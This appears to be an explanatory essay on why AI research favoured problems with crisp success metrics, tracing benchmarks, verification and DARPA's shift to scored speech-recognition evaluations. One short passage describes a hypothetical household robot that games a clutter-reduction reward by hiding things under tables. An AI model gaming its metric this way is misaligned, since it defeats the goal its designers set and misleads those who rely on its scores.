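# Why AI research concentrated on problems with clear success metrics

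## What is a crisp success metric?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform every human on some tasks. With the best-known successes, hardly anybody had to argue about whether the system had succeeded. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual examples. The chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Watson beat two of the strongest players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Later programs beat the best humans at the board games Go and shogi, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure more accurately than the most capable scientists can. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds poker, where the program Libratus beat champions in 2017.

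More recent results mostly fit the pattern too. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, and faster methods of multiplying matrices. It also mentions AI work on new medical uses for existing drugs, which can't be judged until experiments are done. But most of the celebrated systems played games, predicted measurable quantities, or produced checkable answers. This pattern has several possible explanations, which are easy to confuse without clearly defined terms.

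### Basic terms

A *metric* is a rule that turns a system's output into a number or a verdict. For example, the usual metric in speech recognition is the share of words the system transcribes wrongly. *Ground truth* means the answers that scorers treat as correct, such as a protein structure measured in a laboratory.

A *benchmark* is a task, a dataset or environment, and a metric that a research community shares to compare methods. One example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish the ability a benchmark is meant to measure from the task and metric used to measure it. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write short answers to the problems, and the metric is "exact match", which counts an answer as right only if it equals the stored one.

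A *held-out test set* is data that the builders of a system keep back and use only to score it. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace what is probably the first one to the 1960s, when a researcher named Bledsoe trained a character-recognition program on the handwriting of 40 people and tested it on the handwriting of ten others. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the reasoning in symbols. Let *f* be the system, let the test set *D* consist of inputs *x* with correct answers *y*, and let ℓ be the penalty for a wrong answer. The score is the average penalty on the test set:

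$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D} \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Researchers want to know a system's average penalty on all the cases it might be given, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The average penalty on the test set is a fair estimate of R(f) if the test data had no influence on the system, the test items are independent samples from the same population as the future cases, and there are enough test items.

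A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they want but find hard to measure. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for students' understanding.

*Superhuman* means better than the best humans, or than a stated group of experts, at a defined task. The strongest chess program of 2024 was superhuman in the first sense. Its Elo rating (a measure of strength that rises with wins and falls with losses) was 3643, while the highest human rating on record was 2882. Shah and colleagues calculate from this gap that the program has an expected win rate of 98.8%.

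The use of "superhuman" varies, though. The scale of AI performance that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), reserves the word for systems that outperform 100% of humans. Yet the version in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo one level lower, as "virtuoso" systems, at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Even in Go, the comparison is less certain when no human has played the program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) includes several estimates of the strength of a copy of the program AlphaZero running with limited search. They range from the world's top 300 to slightly above the best player, and one method gave a rating of 3813, just under the top human's 3845.

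### Where an undisputed verdict comes from

A *crisp success metric* is one that people fix in advance, that gives the same result whoever applies it, and that takes little or no human judgement to score. These results come from three main sources.

The rules of a game are one example of a crisp success metric. The rules of Go specify which final positions count as a win, and any referee or program that applies them correctly reaches the same result. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes game rules as a perfect verifier, where a verifier is any procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is right.

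A prediction can also be scored against a later measurement. Forecasters can compare a forecast for Thursday with Thursday's instrument readings, and researchers can compare a predicted protein structure with laboratory measurements. The measurements contain errors, and someone has to choose a formula for the distance between prediction and measurement, but they can choose it before seeing any predictions. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) counts "objective truth" among the reasons for AI's success in both fields, and fixed rules among the reasons for its success in board games. It also lists abundant data in all three cases, so these examples alone can't show how much clear success metrics contributed.

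The last source is a mechanical check, such as a software test or, more strictly, a proof checker. Lean, the proof checker in most of the recent news, is a programming language in which people or AI systems write out a proof in full. A small core program called the kernel then verifies every step. The kernel can check even very long proofs. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to roughly 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, endorsed the proof the next day, before anyone could have read it.

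The endorsement rested on four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), goes through them:

1. Does the formal statement really express the Riemann hypothesis? Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which specialists had examined many times.
2. Does the whole body of code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical.
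3. Has anyone slipped in an altered definition or an extra axiom? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a fresh copy of the statement and found no substitution.
4. Could the kernel itself be faulty? Several separately written kernels rechecked the exported proof, a file of 61.6 gigabytes. One of them took 27 minutes and 42 seconds.

A machine cannot settle the first question, whether the formal statement matches the intended mathematical claim. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that a user can override Lean's standard definitions and then prove something that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. If a statement is not yet in Mathlib, an expert has to confirm that it matches the claim. People make this judgement once, when they write and check the statement, and every later attempt on the problem relies on it. Some mathematicians now wait for machine verification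 before they publish. Tristan Buckmaster, for example, held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it, according to Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity (2026).

### A scale from Go to policy advice

For most tasks, success is less clear-cut than in a game of Go but more clear-cut than in a matter of taste. The table ranks six of them roughly from most to least crisp.

| Task | Who or what decides success | Where human judgement enters |
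|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | The rules, which a program can apply | In the writing of the rules |
| Predicting a protein structure | A laboratory measurement of the same protein | In the choice of distance formula and the reading of the experiment |
| Labelling a photograph | Labels that people attached to it beforehand | In every label, and in the list of labels allowed |
| Translating a novel | Readers who know both languages | In every reading |
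| Writing a persuasive speech | The audience, by changing its mind or not | In the choice of audience, question and moment to ask |
| Giving sound policy advice | Later events, and people who disagree about which outcomes are good | At every stage |

Photograph labelling is scored less exactly than Go, because the ground truth is a human opinion. A program only has to check whether a label matches the one a person gave earlier, but where two breeds of spaniel look alike, the answer counted as correct is whatever that person wrote down.

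Translation is hard to score because a text can have many good translations. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a distinction between a task as people describe it, such as "language translation", and its form in a particular benchmark, such as English texts paired with German translations. A program can instantly measure how closely a new translation resembles the benchmark's German text, but a fine translation of a novel would score badly if it used different words throughout.

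Whether a persuasive speech has a crisp success metric is debatable. A researcher can poll listeners before and after, and the shift in opinion is a fairly exact number, arguably crisper than anything available for the novel. But that number applies only to those listeners, on that question, on that day, and it doesn't establish whether the speech was good. Policy advice is harder to measure in nearly every respect. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, while finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Advice on pensions or policing has the same delay, and nobody sees what would have happened under the advice that was rejected.

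These difficulties are of different kinds. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One commenter there expects AI to automate tasks that are hard to verify only because checking is expensive much sooner than the rest. The diet is partly a task of this kind, because a long enough trial would settle much of the question, but no trial would settle which translation of a novel is best.

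Tasks can also become crisper. Wei notes that work done in advance can make checking easy, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics contest or a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Benchmark designers do this work routinely, and most of their metrics are crisp. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of them and was the only method in 40.7%, while human ratings contributed in 13.0% and were the only method in 1.8%.

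### Importance and validity are separate matters

A crisp metric does not make a problem important. One of Wei's examples of an ideally checkable problem is finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. The Riemann hypothesis is about as checkable, and mathematicians had wanted an answer for 167 years. Pension advice affects millions of people, but there is no scorer for it.

A crisp metric also doesn't guarantee validity, which is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the relation as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference. A crisp metric lets people agree on M(F), but the assumptions need their own evidence, and inferences from exact scores go wrong when those assumptions are false.

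Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A language model's AIME score is exact and repeatable, but it is a poor guide to how well the model handles large numbers. Similarly, the weather forecasting benchmark WeatherBench gives exact forecast errors, but a government choosing a model to use needs to know the consequences of those errors for decisions based on the forecasts. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the scores justify such a choice only if they reflect those consequences.

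The gap between the metric and the goal matters more once a system learns from the score, because the system can exploit anything the metric leaves out to raise its score with little effort. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter because its designers want a tidy home. It could end up pushing things under the tables. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models by trial and error, rates this gap by domain. The gap is low for matching the answers to mathematics problems but high for search behaviour, "because the check isn't the goal", even though a program does all the scoring in both domains.

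### Attention, trainability and visibility

Three claims could each explain why the famous superhuman results in AI came on problems with crisp success metrics. All three could be true, and people often treat them as one claim.

Researchers focused their attention on problems they could score, so most successes came on those problems. Wei observes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years had answers that everyone agreed on, and checks that were fast, easy to run in bulk and closely tied to quality. He thinks a benchmark without these properties would be unlikely to become popular.

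The *trainability* argument is that a program that learns by trial and error needs each trial evaluated, and an automatic metric can evaluate millions. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* cites AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its only feedback came from the rules of Go, which determined who won. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

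Another claim, *visibility*, is that only scored successes can be recognized as superhuman. A weak Go player can count the points at the end of a game between two masters but cannot reliably grade a legal argument better than any lawyer could write. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* raises the same concern about science, strategy and medicine. "Superhuman" is also harder to define in such areas. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) tries to define a superhuman system across games in general, including those where one player's gain need not be another's loss, and has to add a condition that human experts judge its play to be no worse than average.

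If attention alone explains AI's success on problems with clear metrics, the same effort spent on translation or policy advice would have brought comparable success. If trainability explains it, that effort would have achieved less. If visibility is the main explanation, some systems may already surpass human experts at tasks where nobody can demonstrate it. Wei supports his law by noting that most benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But a field that works almost entirely on checkable problems will solve checkable problems whether or not they are easier to learn, so attention could explain the same record.

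## Why did research funders begin to demand scores?

For its first three decades, American AI research relied mainly on money from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972). The US government set up the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Until the mid-1980s, the agency seldom asked AI researchers for results that an outsider could score. It began asking for them in speech recognition, which funders had largely abandoned.

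### Funding people, not projects

J. C. R. Licklider, who directed ARPA's early computing work from 1962 to 1964, had the rule "Fund people, not projects!" According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, ARPA followed this rule in 1963 when it gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million, worth more than $20 million in 2023. Much of the money went to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI. Grants of two or three million dollars a year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon followed, with few conditions.

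The grantees also helped ARPA decide what to fund. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems (programs that reason from rules supplied by human specialists), remembered meetings where 20 or 30 of them discussed science for a few days and helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. He said the founders' students were "in" and other people were out. In the early 1970s, researchers came under pressure to show that their work had military uses. Their attempts were so poor that agency staff wrote the justifications themselves and attached them to the proposals. Feigenbaum said the researchers never saw these justifications.

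A respectable argument for this arrangement was that nobody can predict which basic research will pay off, so the scientists closest to it should choose the topics and their colleagues should judge the results. Colleagues do this through peer review and by taking up or ignoring each other's ideas, which Koch and Peterson call "organic" evaluation. They contrast it with "formal" evaluation, in which a central body scores everyone on one or a few standard measures.

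Organic evaluation works if colleagues roughly agree on what good work looks like, but AI researchers didn't. John McCarthy, another founder, thought reasoning followed rules of formal logic, while Minsky thought intelligence emerged from many limited modules interacting. Minsky said of McCarthy's approach, "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." A funder who asked experts which approach was working would have heard different answers at different universities.

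Researchers could offer demonstrations, but the computers of the time were too weak for realistic tasks, so the demonstrations used "toy problems" such as simplified chess positions, virtual robots that moved virtual blocks, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. Some of these had clear success metrics. Anyone can check a solution to the Tower of Hanoi, for example. But it was doubtful that success on toy problems would carry over to larger ones, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially from the Tower of Hanoi to checkers to chess, and a method that works on a small puzzle may be useless on a big one. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early language researcher, called the belief that toy problems would lead to general intelligence "the fallacy of the first step". In 1957 Herbert Simon, whose own work included the Tower of Hanoi, predicted that a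 computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

ARPA's managers could not easily spot the problem. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman of a billion-dollar computing initiative in the 1980s. According to the history, the managers often lacked the technical knowledge to assess the work, and the grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing each other in front of them. The managers therefore went by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness", noticing whether a speaker was confident or halting and watching the other grantees in the audience for signs of what was good. This was in the 1980s, so parts of DARPA were still judging research by the speaker's manner when another part began to score it.

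### John Pierce's two attacks

Language research had lost its backing much earlier. In the 1950s and early 1960s, government agencies paid for research on machine translation. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, reported on the results in 1966. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) summarises its case. The committee thought that people had overestimated the demand for translation, and that the country had enough human translators to meet it once obstacles to using them were removed. Readers of machine translations took longer and understood less, even after a human editor had corrected the text, and the editing made the process more expensive than ordinary translation.

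ALPAC still wanted the government to support computational linguistics as a science, but it did not expect this to improve machine translation. It recommended spending on computer aids for human translators and on ways to measure the quality of their work. According to the historian John Hutchins, whom Cieri and colleagues quote, the report "virtually ended" American research on machine translation for more than a decade.

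The committee had therefore used reading time, comprehension and cost as measurements of a sort. It could have recommended funding machine translation on condition that these figures improved, but they served instead as grounds for ending the funding.

Three years later Pierce wrote a harsher letter about speech recognition to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the subject's appeal to investors with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor". He doubted that anyone needed the technology. People did very well with keyboards and screens, he wrote, and wanting to talk to a computer was like insisting that a car respond to "gee", the command that turns a horse to the right. He also objected to the field's methods, because he wanted research from which "simple, clear, sure knowledge is gained"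 and did not think speech recognition was producing any.

Koch and Peterson say that Pierce's criticism largely ended interest in funding computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, with one exception in the 1970s. Cieri and colleagues agree that his letter did damage. They call his wish for measurable outcomes laudable but fault him for not imagining how the technology might improve or be used. They are hardly neutral, since they work at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which was founded with DARPA money in 1992 to supply data for this kind of research. But Pierce was plainly wrong about the usefulness of talking to computers.

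### A target that researchers met

The exception was ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme. Koch and Peterson date it to 1972–1975, but it began in 1971, with a five-year term, and ran until 1976. A study group under Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon had written the specification, and it was far more exact than anything Licklider had asked for. Within five years, a system had to:

- accept connected speech, with no pauses between words, from many speakers;
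- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, within a constrained task and a grammar designed for that task;
- make semantic errors, meaning mistakes about what the speaker meant, less than 10% of the time;
- use no more than about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech.

This was ambitious, because researchers then had almost no experience with connected speech. Expectations were also high. Turn's 1974 report for DARPA, *The Use of Speech for Man-Computer Communication*, predicted that research then under way would make spoken communication with computers technically and economically feasible "in a few years".

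At the end of the five years, two systems from Carnegie Mellon, Harpy and Hearsay-II, performed best. Harpy recognised male and female speakers with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It met the specification that the study group had set in advance, and exceeded parts of it. The programme had succeeded by that standard, but DARPA then stopped funding such research for ten years.

The terms of the target probably explain part of the disappointment, because a system could meet all of them and still be useless to an officer who wanted to give a computer spoken orders. The task and grammar were constrained, so a system only had to decide which of the permitted sentences it had heard, which is much easier than following free speech. The error limit applied to meaning, so a misheard word did not count if the system still understood the request. The target also allowed so much computing that a machine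 executing a million instructions a second could have spent five minutes on each second of speech.

Another weakness of the target was that it only set a pass mark. Once Harpy had passed, DARPA could not use the specification to judge whether the next system was an improvement. Nor could it use the specification to predict how Harpy would perform on a different task. A number fixed in advance was therefore not enough to keep a sponsor's confidence. The programme that restarted the funding added a test that researchers could repeat on shared recordings.

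### Testing recognisers on the same recordings

The tools for such a test came largely from people who made, bought or certified equipment. In 1981 George Doddington and Thomas Schalk of Texas Instruments published a comparison of commercial speech recognisers, using recordings of 20 separate words: the ten digits and commands such as "erase", "enter" and "stop". The recordings later went into the public domain.

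In 1985 David Pallett published a paper on how to assess speech recognisers, with suggestions from a working group of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. Pallett worked at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A score means little unless readers know how the test was run, so his procedure has testers report the speakers, the vocabulary, how they trained the device, the room and microphone, and the statistical limits of the result.

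Pallett applied the procedure in a study published in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop (ed. Baumann, 1986). He played the Texas Instruments recordings to a commercial recogniser that cost about $1,000. Eight men and eight women had each spoken every word 16 times for the test, for a total of 5,120 utterances. They had also recorded separate examples for training the device. It recognised 99.24% of the test utterances correctly. Its error rate was half that of the second-best recogniser in Doddington and Schalk's comparison, which had cost $65,000 five years earlier.

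Pallett could draw that conclusion because both devices were tested on the same recordings. He was more cautious when he compared his results on the spoken alphabet with those of a research system tested by Ron Cole and colleagues, writing only that the comparison "suggests" the strength of Cole's approach. The commercial device mistook 14.92% of letters for other letters, and Cole's system had an overall error rate of 10.5%. But Cole had used different speakers and recordings, and his system was tested on speakers it had not been trained on.

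The study also showed how quickly a test can become too easy. The device scored 99.24% on the 20 words, which left little room to show improvement. It scored only 84.88% on the alphabet. Most of its mistakes came from nine letters that rhyme in American English, such as B, D and E, and it recognised D barely more than half the time. The same speakers had recorded both sets, so Pallett could move to a harder test without changing anything else.

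### Who made measurement a condition?

DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, and accounts differ about who deserves the credit. Koch and Peterson name Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget. In their telling, Sears proposed in 1985 that research groups compete to transcribe the most words correctly from recordings they had never heard. The winner would get the grant, all the groups would have to share their methods, and DARPA could measure numerically what its money had achieved. Charles Wayne, who had just arrived from the National Security Agency, then organised the first competition in 1987.

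Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne instead, as does Mark Liberman, who later wrote a history of the programme with Wayne. Church and Hestness write that Wayne restarted the funding "by emphasizing evaluation", and that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s and lived through these events, but he was recalling them more than thirty years later.

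The 1986 workshop proceedings are better evidence because they date from the time. In February 1986, Sears was already running a programme with researchers from nine laboratories. At the end of the workshop, he announced that Pallett would manage performance evaluation and data collection. The funding and the plan to measure performance therefore both came before Wayne's 1987 competition.

The proceedings give less support to the idea that Sears wanted the groups to compete for grants. He told them that the essence of the programme was cooperation, and that they should avoid duplicating each other's techniques and use whatever worked, whoever had developed it. He still relied on demonstrations. He had recently watched one at Carnegie Mellon, expected another that September, and closed by asking everyone to keep in mind "a relevant demonstration of results".

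Four outside experts at the workshop, including Fred Jelinek of IBM, warned that a speaker can always make a speech recogniser fail, sometimes without trying. They called for good and sufficient test data to make sure that the systems were robust. A demonstration is not enough to show this, because the people giving it can choose a speaker and sentences that suit the system.

On this evidence, Sears brought measurement into the programme and Wayne made it central. By 1991 it governed nearly all of the programme's work. Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* describes tests for recognising speech, understanding spoken questions about air travel, and extracting facts from news reports. DARPA's work on machine translation was only beginning that year, and an important part of its first phase was deciding how to evaluate it. AAAI, the main American society for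 AI research, summarises Liberman and Wayne's history in similar terms, saying that DARPA set "crisp, aggressive, and quantitative technical objectives" and backed them with strong funding over several years.

The need for scores also affected which problems DARPA chose. Cieri and colleagues note that the new speech programme began with people reading aloud, within restricted subjects. A computer could score a system on this speech by comparing its output with the script and counting the wrong words. Ordinary conversation was closer to what users would eventually want, but it was harder to recognise, and people had to transcribe it before anyone could score a system.

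### Distrust, or a wish to compare?

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that experts usually adopt strict quantitative rules under pressure from outsiders who distrust their judgement, rather than because their own work requires them. In his account, weak or divided professions give in to this pressure most easily. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of his main cases, developed formal cost-benefit analysis while powerful opponents were challenging its projects.

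Much of the history of speech recognition fits Porter's thesis. The experts disagreed about what counted as good work, Pierce had accused them of deceit, and their funding had disappeared. DARPA began its formal evaluations partly to guard against fraud, and many researchers did not welcome them. Liberman told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared formal evaluation to "being in first grade again", and Koch and Peterson think researchers accepted it because money was scarce. Church and Hestness remember evaluation as "a tough sell". They write that evaluation sections were still unusual in language processing papers in the early 1990s but were standard ten years later. Researchers would probably have published more scores before then if they had wanted them.

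But distrust can't be the whole explanation, because researchers in several fields had built shared tests without pressure from a suspicious funder. Church and Hestness point out that information retrieval, the study of how to search documents, had used shared tasks since the 1960s. Each task had a library of documents, a set of test queries, and people's judgements about which documents were relevant to each query. Researchers scored a search system on precision (what share of the documents it returned were relevant) and recall (what share of the relevant documents it returned). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s and attributes them to "little more than common sense and intuition". In the 1980s, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), graduate student David Aha put several datasets online for machine learning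 researchers, who needed better benchmarks to show that their methods worked on non-trivial tasks.

Speech researchers also wanted comparable results before DARPA required them. In *Statistical Assessment of Speech System Performance*, Moshier offered rules of thumb for adjusting the scores of recognisers tested by different people under different conditions, because many in his conference audience had the job of comparing such systems. The National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on standards for speech technology in 1982. Baker, Pallett and Bridle (1983) addressed the subject in *Speech recognition performance assessments and available databases* at the field's main signal-processing conference. McCarthy called for more rigorous evaluation in his presidential address to America's AI society in 1984.

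The two explanations overlap, since a buyer choosing between commercial recognisers has good reason not to rely on the manufacturers' own figures. Doddington and Schalk's comparison served buyers as well as researchers. But Porter's thesis is about outsiders who distrust a whole profession, whereas a buyer only needs to know which machine makes fewer mistakes.

The timing also makes it unlikely that distrust alone led funders to demand scores. ALPAC and Pierce's letter expressed plenty of distrust in the 1960s, but they led to cuts, not to a shared test. The collapse of the expert systems business badly damaged AI's reputation, but it mostly came too late to have prompted Sears, who had appointed Pallett before funding dried up in the late 1980s. Companies had sold expert systems for ambitious jobs such as medical diagnosis, but the programs failed badly whenever their rules left something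 out. Koch and Peterson retell a story in which a medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule to exclude it. The collapse may help explain why other branches of AI later accepted scoring, but DARPA was already cautious about speech recognition before then.

The wish to compare systems explains why usable recordings and test procedures existed by 1985, but distrust better explains why DARPA made them a condition of funding. AT&T's participation helps to separate the two motives. DARPA was not funding AT&T in 1991, yet Wayne reports that it took part voluntarily in the regular speech evaluations, so it evidently found the comparison useful in itself. DARPA did fund most of the other groups in the programme, which gave them less choice. An IEEE working group could only recommend a way of testing, whereas DARPA, as Freiesleben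 and Zezulka observe, had the authority and resources to make shared tests the norm in AI research.

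## How does the common task framework work, and why did it spread?

DARPA built its shared-test programmes on what is called the *common task framework*, in which several teams work on one defined task with shared data and automatic scoring, and a neutral evaluator runs the official tests. DARPA's evaluator was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, presents the design as an answer to John Pierce's attacks. Neutral scoring protected sponsors from deceit, and requiring teams to disclose their methods would produce the reliable knowledge that Pierce had found lacking.

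### The procedure

A project ran in roughly this order:

1. The organisers worked out a detailed definition of the task in consultation with the researchers.
2. They published the definition and an evaluation plan before any other work began.
3. NIST wrote the scoring software and released it at the start.
4. Every team received the same training data, along with "development test" data for checking its own progress.
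5. NIST held back a separate set of evaluation data.
6. At fixed intervals the teams ran their systems on the withheld data, and NIST scored the output.
7. The teams met to discuss the results, and each had to explain its methods to the sponsor and to its rivals.

Defining the task takes the most judgement. *Datasets*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, lists some of the decisions: which problem to pose, what exactly a system must predict, how to sample the data, and how to score the answers. The task should be too hard for existing methods but not so hard that people give up. Researchers were consulted on these decisions, and publishing them early made it difficult for anyone to change the criteria once results came in.

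TIMIT, a speech collection that DARPA paid for, is an example of the shared data. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, divided into training and test portions. It held about five hours of speech from 630 people, who read ten sentences each. Most of them worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. A good score on TIMIT was therefore stronger evidence that a system worked for speakers like these than for everyone else.

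Requiring participants to disclose how their systems worked allowed the field to learn from a ranking. Sundheim (1991) explained why in her account of a series of tests for programs that extract information from English text. The scores make it straightforward to compare systems, and readers who know how each system works can then judge its techniques. Judgments about techniques are less reliable, because a system has many parts and a single score doesn't show which of them were responsible for the result.

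### Word error rate

To score a speech recogniser, a program needs only the system's output and a correct transcript, called the reference. It lines up the two texts in the way that requires the fewest corrections, then counts the wrong words (substitutions, *S*), the missing words (deletions, *D*) and the extra words (insertions, *I*). If the reference has *N* words, the *word error rate* is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

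TIMIT includes the sentence "Bright sunshine shimmers on the ocean", which has six words. If a recogniser produces "Bright sun shine shimmers on ocean", it has substituted "sun" for "sunshine", inserted "shine" and deleted "the". *S*, *I* and *D* are therefore each 1, and the word error rate is 3/6, or 50%.

Most readers would consider that transcript nearly perfect. Two of its three errors come from a single misplaced space, and the third is a word that hardly matters. Dropping "not" from a doctor's instructions would count as one error, the same as dropping "the". As Koch and Peterson note, researchers accepted that counting correct words was a crude measure that ignored meaning, idiom and how important each word was to the sentence. But anyone who ran the program on the same two files got the same number, almost immediately.

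### A precursor on punch cards

Researchers had tried a shared test nearly thirty years earlier. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs wanted to compare methods for recognising handwritten characters. Until then, only the inventors of each method had tested it. Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write the 26 capital letters and the ten digits, scanned the 1,800 characters as 12-by-12 grids of black or white dots, and stored them on punch cards. Woody Bledsoe and his colleague Browning had reported an accuracy of 78.4% for their own method. Highleyman and Kamentsky's copy of that method scored 19.6% on the new characters, according to Orr and Kang.

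Bledsoe thought the figure was far too low and asked for the cards, which Highleyman posted to him. This led to the experiment with 40 writers for training and ten for testing. After some tuning, Bledsoe got about 40% of the characters right, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* recounts. That was twice what his critics had found and half what he had first reported. Neither published figure had been a good guide, which became clear only after a second team used the same data. Bledsoe blamed the small number of samples and suggested that a good recogniser might need a thousand alphabets.

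Other researchers then had a figure to beat. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used Bledsoe's division of the data and reached 58.3%. John Munson, Richard Duda and Peter Hart of the Stanford Research Institute later reached 68.3%. They also informally tested people on the characters. The people scored 84.3%, so part of the difficulty came from the coarse scans.

Highleyman's cards had several features of the later framework, but they did not change the field, and by the late 1980s few people remembered them. Perhaps fewer than twenty copies went out, and by 1963 Highleyman had left both Bell Labs and this line of research. He had never meant the data as a formal standard, which he thought should be "well thought out" and more complete. Nobody ran regular tests on the data or held back the answers, and no sponsor made its use a condition of funding.

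### BBN against Carnegie Mellon

Charles Wayne's first DARPA competition, in 1987, had two entrants. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a *hidden Markov model*. This model treats speech as a chain of states that nobody can observe directly, such as the successive sounds in a word. Each state has some probability of leading to each of the others and of producing a given acoustic measurement. The builders estimate these probabilities from transcribed recordings. To recognise a new utterance, the program searches for the words most likely to have produced it.

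BBN's narrow win surprised everyone involved, and it might have been a fluke. Wayne invited five more teams the following year, and this time the statistical approach beat the rule-based approach by a wide margin.

The contest raised the standing of hidden Markov models, which dated from the 1960s. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that theoretically minded linguists used to dismiss the models as "dumb engineering". AI researchers had argued for decades about which approach was right, and a crude count of words now gave a clear answer on at least one task. The winning statistical approach could also improve with more recordings and faster computers, whereas a rule-based system improved only as fast as experts could write rules.

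Liberman thinks the form of the test favours statistical methods. Speech is ambiguous, and when every program has to interpret the same ambiguous evidence, the task becomes "a sort of gambling game". A program does best with accurate estimates of the odds, and those require a lot of data. This makes shared data more valuable, which draws more people into the shared task.

This story warrants caution, partly because it comes mainly from Koch and Peterson, whose interviewees included people at BBN, the winning side. In addition, the contest measured transcription, so a linguist who wanted to understand how people process speech could accept the result and still think the winning system explained nothing.

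### Why the method spread

Sponsors could now follow progress without being experts. Repeated scores on a common scale also showed improvements beyond a pass mark like the one Harpy met in 1976. In Liberman's experience, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a limit set by the task and the quality of the data. If the yearly reduction were 10%, an error rate of 20% would fall to 18% after one year and to about 7% after ten. The first year's improvement would show on a graph, but nobody watching a demonstration would notice it. *Datasets* quotes Kenneth Church as saying that such graphs helped to sell the research to potential sponsors.

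Scores can level off early, though sponsors can at least see when this happens. In 2004 Ellen Voorhees of NIST told Information Today that top scores on the standard document-search test had improved little for several years. More and more teams were matching the earlier leaders, but none was surpassing them. She attributed this partly to teams putting their effort into newer tasks.

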